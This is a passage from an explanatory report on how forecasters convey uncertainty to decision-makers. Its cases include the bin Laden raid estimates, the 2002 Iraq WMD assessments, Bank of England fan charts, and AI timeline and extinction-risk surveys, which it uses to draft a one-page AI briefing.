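Most people in the room were near 80%, so these four figures don't show how many people held each view. Counting every person's estimate gives a similar answer. For example, if one of ten advisers were at 95%, six at 80%, and one each at 60%, 40% and 30%, their average would be 70.5%.

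The estimates were probably not equally credible. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the Red Team's, because its members had orders to be sceptical. Leaving out that 40% estimate raises the average to 78%. The estimate from the officer leading the search might deserve a discount too, because the officer may have grown attached to their own evidence. It is harder to decide how to weigh Morell's estimate. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and was wary of reading too much into fragments, which could have been either a useful corrective or a distraction. If Obama had weighted the other three estimates equally, he would have had to give the 40% estimate nearly three-quarters of the total weight to reach 50%.

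People often lower their estimates when the odds are ambiguous, and they tend to fall back on fifty-fifty when a question is complicated. Friedman and Zeckhauser are wary of both habits. They think caution belongs in the judgement of how bad a failed raid would be. A president who dreads failure can demand a higher probability before he acts, but if he also lowers the probability itself, he counts the same fear twice. When estimating threats, a cautious adviser raises the number instead, and the person who receives it cannot undo the adjustment.

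The average can still mislead when the advisers know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who each start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that it has been secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should go higher than either of them. If the two clues are independent, the size of the increase follows from the odds. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The arms imports multiply them by 8.1 and the exercises by 12.7:

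0.053 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4, which is a probability of about 84%

In the bin Laden debate the main participants had probably all seen the same evidence, so averaging was reasonable.

The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks that Friedman and Zeckhauser misread Obama. He thinks Obama was admitting that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, rather than putting the probability at 0.5. Kay cites Obama's later remark that the discussion had produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay is probably right about what Obama meant, but by ordering the raid, Obama still committed himself to the view that the chance was high enough to justify the risk. If he was willing to act at 50%, he would also have acted at 69%, so his summary did not change his decision. The difference would have mattered only to a president whose threshold lay between the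 two figures, who would have called off the raid even though his advisers' estimates supported it.

### How far an estimate could move

Obama also had to decide when to act. Another month of watching the compound might have produced better evidence, but it would also have given bin Laden more time to notice and leave. An agency's confidence level doesn't help with that choice, because it describes the evidence the agency already has. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define the term "confidence".

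In the bin Laden article they propose that analysts report an estimate's "responsiveness" instead, meaning how far it might shift within a stated time as new information arrives. They describe three situations, each starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound:

| What a further month could bring | Possible estimates at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Nothing new to collect | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
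| Minor new evidence | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 0% (a 5% chance) |
| Possibly decisive evidence | 100% (a 35% chance), 0% (a 15% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70%, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it today. But the rows lead to different decisions. Suppose a president will act on anything above 55%. If there is nothing new to collect, waiting is pointless because none of the possible results would stop him. If decisive evidence might arrive, a month's delay has a 15% chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house. Three advisers could all say "70%, moderate confidence," and he would not know which situation he was in.

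### Do numbers make officials bolder?

People often object that percentages make a guess look like a measurement and so tempt leaders into risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials attending two advanced military education programmes in the United States. Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

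The officials read invented cases and rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the proposed action and for waiting for more information. In one case, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead of these phrases. Both versions included a warning that the judgements were subjective and the information incomplete.

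The 199 officials in one sample saw only this case. Support for the raid averaged 5.33 among those given words and 4.52 among those given numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other sample, of 208 officials, also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Numbers lowered their support for action by only 0.10 across all three cases, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 on the same version of the hostage case. The evidence that numbers lower officials' support for action therefore comes mostly from one case. Among 1,458 members of the public recruited online, numbers lowered support by 0.45 overall.

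So the feared effect did not appear, and where numbers made a clear difference they made people more cautious. Friedman and colleagues don't know why. Officials may have weighed the risks more carefully, or they may simply dislike basing a decision on a number. The hostage case suggests a possible reason. Rescue requires the hostages to be there and the soldiers to succeed:

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

An official who sees the numbers can work out that the mission has little better than an even chance of success, while "likely" and "very likely" sound more encouraging. The experiment can't show whether officials reasoned this way, but if they did, the numbers improved the decision.

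Officials did do worse with numbers when they had to make the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another online group estimated how likely it was that, for example, Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. They gave extreme answers more often, and their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for people using phrases. The gap in scores shrank to 6% when the researchers scored the phrases by what people usually mean by them, and there was no significant gap among the better-performing half of the officials.

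This is in tension with the tournament evidence that rounding forecasts into words makes them less accurate. But the tournament forecasters had regular feedback, while the officials answered a single survey. Limiting people to a few probability terms may restrain careless estimators, but it may also discard useful precision when the estimator is careful.

### Officials' own sense of the odds

Officials also bring their own hunches to a briefing. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the accuracy of such hunches by surveying 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were studying at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at the NATO Defense College. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers and the rest civilians. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence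 than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

When officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Statements they rated as more probable were true more often, so they did have relevant knowledge, but they lost most of its benefit by being overconfident. This overconfidence appeared in all nineteen groups that Friedman surveyed between 2015 and 2023.

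The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one sample for the chance that Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An official asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster by some date might therefore give an answer that implies a higher chance of disaster than one asked how likely it is that no disaster will happen. A chair can check for this by asking both questions.

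A short training slightly improved officials' scores. Before the survey, Friedman showed 689 officials how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes on this material. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen it, and almost all of the gain came from more cautious answers. The trained group still scored worse than someone who always answers 50%. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect would last a week.

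He advises treating a "likely" event as closer to 60% than to 90%, and marking down other people's certainty in the same way. Most of Obama's advisers put the probability at about 80%, but when officials in the surveys said 80%, they were right 55% of the time. If the advisers were as overconfident as those officials, Obama's fifty-fifty estimate was closer to the truth than the 69% average.

The CIA's analysts may not have been overconfident. The surveys of security professionals recorded quick guesses, mostly about facts, whereas the CIA's analysts had worked on one question for months. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. A president who marked down their finished forecasts would have made them less accurate. Anyone who wants to correct an adviser's probabilities needs a record of how accurate that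 adviser's past forecasts were, and Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such records.

### Reading a wide interval as a narrow one

Officials also have to decide how far a new forecast should change their minds, which depends on how precise it is. The best evidence on how policymakers handle precision comes from development aid. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

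Participants first said how much they expected a cash payment or school meals programme to raise school enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. The researchers then showed them invented results from two further studies, which were better than expected for some people and worse for others. Some saw narrow confidence intervals, some wide ones and some none. Everyone then gave a new distribution.

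Someone who follows the rules of probability moves a fraction k of the way from the old estimate to the new result:

k = (variance of the old belief) / (variance of the old belief + variance of the new result)

Suppose you expect enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study reports a rise of 4. If the study's variance is also 1, you should move halfway to its result, to 3. If its variance is 9, you should move only a tenth of the way, to 2.2. Vivalt and Coville found that the width of the interval affected people's shifts much less than it should have, which they call variance neglect. People also moved further for good news than for bad. By the end, the range in which they thought the true effect lay was 31% narrower than it should have been.

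The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they expected larger effects and were more confident in those expectations, though they knew less about the programmes. Their expectations as a group varied about as widely as the results of real studies, but each policymaker was too confident in one part of that range.

People responded better to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Adding the range containing the middle half of the results also made them more responsive to new information.

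### Applying this to AI forecasts

None of these studies showed officials a forecast about AI, though a direct test may exist elsewhere. The evidence here comes from raids, defence spending, wars and school enrolment. Some of it probably applies to AI forecasts, since the overconfidence appeared in every subject Friedman asked about and got worse when the questions concerned the future. The advice on combining estimates is harder to apply to AI.

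Averaging estimates works when everyone is answering the same question, as in 2011, when every adviser was estimating whether bin Laden was in the compound. AI forecasters who use the same term may be forecasting different events. For example, the 2023 survey had separate median dates for tasks and for occupations, and an average of the two would not be a forecast of either. Forecasters may also have different evidence, because company researchers see unpublished results, so even an average of answers to one question can be too low or too high.

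Friedman and Zeckhauser also limit their argument to the probability of an event. They say it would be wrong to reduce a range of possible outcomes, such as the number of warheads a country has, to a single figure. The date AGI arrives also has a range of possible outcomes, so their reasoning supports telling a minister that the panel's forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but not telling the minister "AGI in 2050".

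Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to weight each estimate by its credibility, which is hard to do without a record of resolved AGI forecasts. Company leaders are in a similar position to the officer who led the search for bin Laden. They are close to the evidence and have a stake in the answer, so a reader could reasonably adjust their estimates up or down. An adviser who knows the minister will receive an average of the estimates also has a reason to exaggerate. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that colleagues can spot this and discount the estimate, but that is easier among a dozen officials who share a file than among forecasters who have never met.

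Responsiveness, or how far an estimate might move with new evidence, transfers better to AI forecasts. An official can't wait until 2050 to see whether a forecast was right, but can ask how far it might move in the next two years and what evidence would move it. The answer will affect whether to legislate now or set up monitoring first. The rule that an estimate can't be expected to rise is also a useful check. A forecaster who expects forecast dates for AGI to keep getting earlier should already be giving an earlier date.

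It is hard to guess whether numerical probabilities would make an official more or less willing to act on AI. In the hostage case, acting was the risky choice, and numbers made people more willing to wait. A minister considering a safety law may see either passing it or keeping the status quo as the riskier choice. If numbers simply make people put off decisions, they could delay a precaution as easily as a reckless launch.

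Variance neglect is a particular worry with AI forecasts because their ranges are so wide. The expert panel's middle range for AGI spans 26 years, even assuming AGI arrives this century. An official who ignores the width would revise a previous belief almost as much as if the range spanned four years. The remedy that worked for Vivalt and Coville could make this worse. Sampling more schoolchildren gives a more precise estimate of a meals programme's effect, but surveying more experts only shows more precisely what experts think. An official who reads that thousands of researchers answered a survey may trust the date more, even though the number of respondents is almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

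A test with officials would take little time. Friedman says running his surveys, processing the answers and giving people individual feedback took about twenty minutes per group. A military college or civil service school could give half a class the AGI forecast as a date and the other half the chance of AGI by 2039, along with the forecast's condition and definition, then ask both halves which precautions they would fund.

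## Short briefings and forecast charts: the 2002 Iraq assessments and the Bank of England

Officials can weigh a caveat only if it is still in the paper they receive. In 2002 the American and British governments each had secret assessments of Iraq's weapons and published a paper on the same subject. Inquiries later compared the versions, so it is possible to trace where individual caveats were dropped.

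The American assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, the kind of joint judgement whose wording had puzzled the State Department in 1951. In October 2002, analysts judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had renewed production of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so that it could have a bomb by the end of the decade. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry's report, compares these claims with what investigators found after the 2003 invasion. They found no stocks of biological agent, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

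### How the American caveats disappeared

The estimate left out its largest caveat, which was how much its judgements depended on a few pieces of evidence. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the tubes matched the size and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts gave the nuclear judgement "moderate confidence". Policymakers could not tell from that phrase that much of the case depended on the tubes being for centrifuges.

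The commissioners blamed analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, rather than for lacking it. They found no sign that political pressure had changed the judgements.

An estimate opens with key judgements, a summary for readers who may not read the rest. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee examined the main judgements in the Iraq estimate, including the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) describes the committee's conclusion that these judgements either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. The estimate also contained many qualifiers, but a word like "probably" does not explain why a claim might be wrong, and the committee complained that analysts had not adequately explained the uncertainties behind the judgements.

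The CIA published an unclassified version in the same month. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Senate committee found this version left out important dissenting opinions and in one case added threatening language that was not in the secret one. An article in the Global Policy Forum's archive gives examples of the changed wording. Readers outside government could not compare the two versions until July 2003, when the White House released extracts of the secret estimate, according to the National Security Archive.

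The president also received intelligence in an even shorter form, the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles with headlines delivered each morning. The WMD Commission thought the articles left little room to express doubt and the headlines left none. Frequent articles on one subject also gave the impression that new evidence was confirming the old, even when every report came from the same source.

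People in the intelligence agencies also began to have serious doubts about Curveball after the October 2002 estimate, but before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. Nobody told Powell, who was then trying to remove questionable claims from his speech.

### The British dossier

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces agreed assessments for ministers, had warned its readers about the limits of the evidence. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence found that the government's dossier, published on 24 September 2002, left out some of those warnings. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, reproduces his findings. The table shows them alongside the American changes.

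| Subject | In the secret assessments | In the public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production (US) | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile (US) | Analysts had little specific information | Omitted |
| Other agencies' dissent (US) | Included | Key dissents omitted |
| Ingredients for sarin and VX (UK) | The size of the stocks was uncertain | Not explicitly mentioned |
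| Production sites (UK) | No intelligence on where they were | Not explicitly mentioned |

Butler thought experienced readers of the secret papers would have noticed the warnings and allowed for them, which the public had no chance to do. The dossier opened with a chapter on how intelligence works, but he thought the document's wording might have made the evidence seem firmer than it was. The dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. He found no deliberate distortion. The government wanted a document to support its policy, while the committee was trying to write a dispassionate assessment.

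Tony Blair's foreword to the Iraq dossier said that some weapons could be "ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them", as The Herald quotes it. That wording left out which weapons he meant and how far they could travel, which readers needed to know. Butler thought this prominent claim should not have been in the dossier, RFE/RL (2004) reported.

The other claim was a conditional forecast that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in one to two years if it obtained fissile material and other key parts abroad. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* criticizes the dossier for not addressing how feasible this condition was. The chance of a bomb is the chance of obtaining the material multiplied by the chance of building a weapon with it. If the chance of building a weapon with the material is 80%, a 5% chance of obtaining it gives a 4% chance of a bomb, and a 50% chance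 gives 40%. The same chapter notes that the dossier did make clear that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. Governments could therefore influence the condition, and a reader who remembered only "one to two years" would miss the option of tightening sanctions.

### The rules that followed

The British government accepted Butler's conclusions and set out its changes in *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005). JIC papers gained an "Assessment Base" box describing how much secret and other information the analysts had used. If the committee can't agree, its chairman records the dissent in a note on the face of the paper. Assessments normally give the most likely case and must clearly label any worst case. Any future public document must keep the government's argument separate from the committee's assessment. Officials received a confidential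 guide to the limitations of intelligence.

The government also created a professional head of intelligence analysis, the forerunner of the office responsible for the probability yardstick. In the United States, ICD 203, the directive that contains the likelihood scale, also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and distinguish evidence from assumptions.

These rules address the omissions that the inquiries found, but a separate box is easy to skip. In Bonnie Wintle's experiment on likelihood terms, definitions helped readers much more when they appeared in the same sentence as the term than when they appeared elsewhere in the document. Information about evidence may work the same way, though she did not test this. "We infer this from one purchase of aluminium tubes" would be hard to miss if it directly followed the nuclear judgement.

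### The Bank of England's fan chart

A central bank must also be brief, but it can use a chart. The Bank of England began publishing fan charts of its inflation forecasts in 1996. In each chart, a line shows past inflation, and shaded bands spread out from it over the next few years. The Bank wanted to show that inflation could miss its central forecast, and in which direction a miss was more likely, without implying false precision.

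The committee that sets interest rates chooses a most likely path for inflation and a width for the distribution around it, drawing on past forecast errors to set the width. It also tilts the distribution if it thinks the risks lie more on one side. The darkest band has a 30% chance of containing inflation in a given quarter. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 30%, so the whole fan covers 90%.

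Suppose the forecast for two years ahead is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points and no tilt. The bands would then be:

30%: 2 ± 0.39 × 1.2, or about 1.5% to 2.5%  
60%: 2 ± 0.84 × 1.2, or about 1.0% to 3.0%  
90%: 2 ± 1.64 × 1.2, or about 0% to 4.0%

Inflation should fall outside the fan one time in ten.

Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping its fan charts. He thought they conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly and that the public paid them little attention. He proposed that the Bank communicate uncertainty by publishing scenarios instead. A fan chart might show a 5% chance of inflation above 4%, but not whether the cause would be energy prices or wages. The Bank might respond differently to each, so a business trying to anticipate interest rates needs to know which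 one to watch. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent domestic inflation.

### What readers took from the charts

In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested whether people could read fan charts. Naylor works at the Bank, though the paper does not represent its views. They showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts whom they recruited through their own contacts. Each person saw five forecasts in different formats and received a bonus for correct answers. The table gives the estimated share of the public who answered correctly.

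| Format | What it showed | Found the most likely value | Gave the right chance for a stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | The most likely path | 80% | Chart gave no probabilities |
| Fan chart | Bands covering 70% and 90% | 79% | 50% |
| Range | Limits covering 99% | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot | Nine forecasters' best guesses | 78% | Chart gave no probabilities |
| Box and whisker | A box covering 50%, lines covering 99% | 74% | 42% |
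| Speedometer | A dial with probabilities printed beside it | 86% | 42% |

Nearly everyone who could read any chart could find the central forecast, so the formats differed mainly in what else they conveyed. The single line and the dot plot gave too little information to answer the probability question. Most experts saw this, but more than three-quarters of the public gave a probability anyway. Half the public thought the single line showed little uncertainty, when it showed nothing about uncertainty. Some readers took the dots, which showed forecasters disagreeing, as a sign that the outcome was fairly certain.

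McMahon and colleagues rate the fan chart best overall because people found it easier to understand than the speedometer, although the speedometer scored slightly higher with the public on the study's combined measures of accuracy. On a seven-point scale for ease of understanding, the public gave the fan chart 4.1 and the speedometer 3.3, while experts gave them 5.8 and 3.4.

In the second part, McMahon and colleagues tested what happens when a forecast turns out to be wrong. They report 1,600 UK participants. Everyone did the task twice and the main analyses contain 1,598 observations, so the number of people may have been nearer 800. The experiment had four stages:

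1. Participants saw twelve years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts, then forecast the next three years.
2. They saw the bank's own forecast, as a single line or as a fan covering either 70% or 90%, and could revise their answers.
3. They learned inflation in the first year, which missed the bank's forecast by a random amount, and revised again.
4. They saw the bank's updated forecast and made a last revision.

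The bank's forecasts were the best possible under the economic model that generated the data, so every miss was bad luck. For the third year, 65% of participants initially gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the bank's. The share rose to 90% once they saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss and recovered to 84% after the update.

The single line was slightly more persuasive at first, keeping people's inflation expectations 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast on average. When inflation then missed the forecast and moved away from where the bank expected it to end up, people who had seen a fan were 0.05 points closer than those who had seen the line. The gap was 0.12 points after a large miss of this kind, and 0.25 if the large miss was upwards. McMahon and colleagues call the fan an "insurance policy" for the bank's credibility.

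The fan chart gives only limited protection after a miss. It made no significant difference across all misses combined, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant once people saw the updated forecast. McMahon and colleagues conclude that the benefit persists, but their figures support this only weakly.

The fan charts did less to reduce overconfidence. Participants had to give a range almost certain to contain the true figure, but 65% to 75% of them gave one narrower than the span covering the middle half of past inflation. For a bell-shaped distribution, a range that contains the true figure 95% of the time is almost three times as wide as that span. Seeing the 90% fan widened people's ranges by only about a tenth of the span.

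These results are some evidence against Bernanke's advice, since half of an ordinary public sample could read a probability from a fan chart and the charts protected a forecaster who had been unlucky. But the experiment does not show that the Bank should reject scenarios, because McMahon and colleagues compared fan charts with other ways of showing a single distribution and left scenarios for later research. They also paid people to study the charts, so the results don't answer the complaint that the public ignores them. Real central banks don't know the true model, so they must estimate how wide a fan should be. An official making a decision could reasonably want both a scenario to show what might go wrong and a chart to show how much room to leave for it.

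### Why readers drop caveats

Forecasters often include caveats that matter to them but mean little to readers. For *From scientific models to decisions* (2025), Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision-makers who work on natural disasters in New Zealand. When asked about uncertainty, a flood scientist described gaps in riverbed measurements and the difficulty of combining those measurements with data on the surrounding land. A decision-maker wanted to know what the uncertainty meant in practice in the short term, rather than how large it was.

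Scientists also held caveats back. One said the uncertainty in their models was so complex that they would never try to explain all of it to a decision-maker, and worried that people who heard too much about uncertainty would stop believing anything.

Numbers didn't always help. One official remembered scientists saying after the 2011 earthquakes that there was "a 40% chance" of another, or that it was a once-in-40-years event. These claims are very different, because a once-in-40-years event has a 2.5% chance of happening in any one year. The 40%, as the official remembered it, had no time period, so nobody could have used it to decide how long to keep a building closed. Another official had pressed a scientist for numbers. Both groups spoke well of scenarios, and one official described weighing a best and a worst case for a flood against local experience.

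Dhungana and colleagues interviewed a small sample, recruited partly through personal recommendations, and recorded what people said they wanted, not which caveats they used. Still, the interviews suggest one reason caveats disappear. "There is uncertainty in the riverbed data" gives an official with ten minutes to choose between actions no reason to prefer one over another. One official recalled learning that a flood model left out the sea walls. That caveat is just as technical, but an emergency manager can learn from it that the map may show too much water behind a wall, and which streets to check before ordering people out.

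### A one-page AI briefing

Suppose a minister must decide whether to fund a unit to monitor advanced AI now or wait five years, and the unit is worth its cost if the chance of AGI by 2039 is above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey implied a chance of about 20%. The briefing should lead with that figure. A headline reading "Experts expect AGI in 2050" would have the same fault the WMD Commission found in the president's headlines, and might lead the minister to wait.

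The survey's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A briefing can omit this condition once the writer has multiplied its probability into the forecast, because nobody in government would act on it separately. The condition in the British dossier was different, because sanctions could affect whether Iraq obtained fissile material. If an AI forecast depends on continued access to advanced chips, for example, the minister needs to see that, since the government can change export policy.

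A definition belongs in a short briefing if a different one would change the decision, as it would have for the 45-minute claim. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A security official may worry about a system that costs twenty times as much, because a rich government could afford it and it could arrive earlier.

The writer should also state whether the forecasts share a source. Three briefings that draw on the same survey are no stronger evidence than one, as the repeated reports on Iraq showed. A dissenting estimate should appear beside the main figure if the two fall on opposite sides of the minister's threshold. If both fall on the same side, as 15% and 20% might, the dissent can go in an annex.

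A briefing can leave out the warning that all forecasts are uncertain, and it can drop "we assess" from every line if the page is clearly labelled as a judgement. The Senate committee was right that deleting those words turned estimates into statements of fact. But keeping them would not have told readers that analysts had little specific information on the stockpile, which was the more useful caveat.

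The Bank's experience is a reason to keep a range of dates in the briefing, even if it might change nothing today. The minister will see more forecasts in later years, and people who had seen a range followed the forecaster more closely after a bad miss. The range takes half a line. A chart could show the probability of AGI rising year by year, which is safer than marking each expert's date with a dot, because people tend to read probabilities into the dots. Scenarios, which the OECD has also written for AI, would need more than one page.

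All of this should sit in the sentences that carry the forecast, since details in a box or a lower summary layer, such as those of the International AI Safety Report, are easy to leave behind when someone shortens the text again. The page might begin:

> A 2026 survey of AI experts implies about a 20% chance by 2039, and 40% by 2050, of AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times their cost. A more expensive system could come sooner. This is one survey of opinion, and nobody has a record of past AGI forecasts to check it against. Funding the monitoring unit now is worthwhile if the chance by 2039 is above 10%.

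## Two headline numbers: a 5% chance of extinction and AGI in 2050

Headlines usually have room for only one number, without the range and condition that a briefing can include. Two well-known AI forecasts have reached the public this way. The 5% chance of human extinction from AI comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The claim that AGI will arrive in 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

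### How the researchers arrived at 5%

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. For the 2023 edition, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part, and that the team paid respondents $50.

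Journalists most often quote the question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The team randomly gave this version to about half the respondents and one of two variants to the rest. One variant added "within the next 100 years", and the other was about a catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". All respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% for every question except the one about losing control, where it was 10%.

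That exception is odd, because a catastrophe caused by people losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the narrower event can't be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so the gap could be chance, but it also appeared in the 2022 edition. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, which makes it seem more likely. Grace takes the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust, which is fair if the claim is only that researchers give answers of a few per cent or more.

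The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have the same median and mean. The mean depends on how high the most worried people's answers are, while the median would stay at 5% if the last answer rose from 55% to 100%.

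A minister who would take a precaution at any probability above 10% would take it if given the mean (16%) but not if given the median (5%). If every respondent is equally credible, the mean is the better guide, by the argument Friedman and Zeckhauser made about the bin Laden estimates, but a few careless answers can distort it more easily. Both figures are accurate reports of the survey, so a speaker can choose 16% to alarm an audience or 5% to calm it.

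Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to respond. Grace's best answer is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have produced the figure. Only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the subject, and about 95% of people who began the survey reached its last page.

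This defence creates another problem, because people who have hardly thought about a question aren't experts on it. Grace accepts that the predictions are inconsistent and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She thinks they are still useful because many people had assumed that nobody working on AI worried about extinction, and the survey showed otherwise.

### From the survey to the headline

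Gizmodo ran the story under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Its first sentence described AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. The writer took the 5% from the general question but took loss of control as the cause from a variant of the question, which had a median answer of 10%.

The headline also left out disempowerment. A future where everyone is alive but machines permanently run the world could count towards the 5%. Grace says there is some evidence that respondents had literal extinction in mind only a small part of the time, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. TIME was more accurate for general readers, reporting that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

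Campaigners had already used the 2022 edition. In *The AI Dilemma*, a widely watched talk from 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI. Only 162 people had answered that version of the question. The team chose them at random from the respondents, so the sampling error on "half" is about 8 percentage points either way, which only slightly weakens the claim. It mattered more that Harris and Raskin used the variant with the highest median and left out its mention of disempowerment. Legislators have also heard similar probabilities from witnesses at hearings.

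### The edition published in 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

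The mean rose by only about two points in a year, though a headline based on the median could say that the risk had doubled. People answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one popular answer to the next, as one changed answer did in the split panel of ten. In the newest survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

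Respondents still disagree, with a quarter of the newest answers at 1% or lower and another quarter at 25% or higher. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything". Grace's team also thinks its sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues it samples from.

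The dates have moved too. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The survey calls these events "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but the questions had different introductions. Before giving a date for full automation, people considered a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well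 give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

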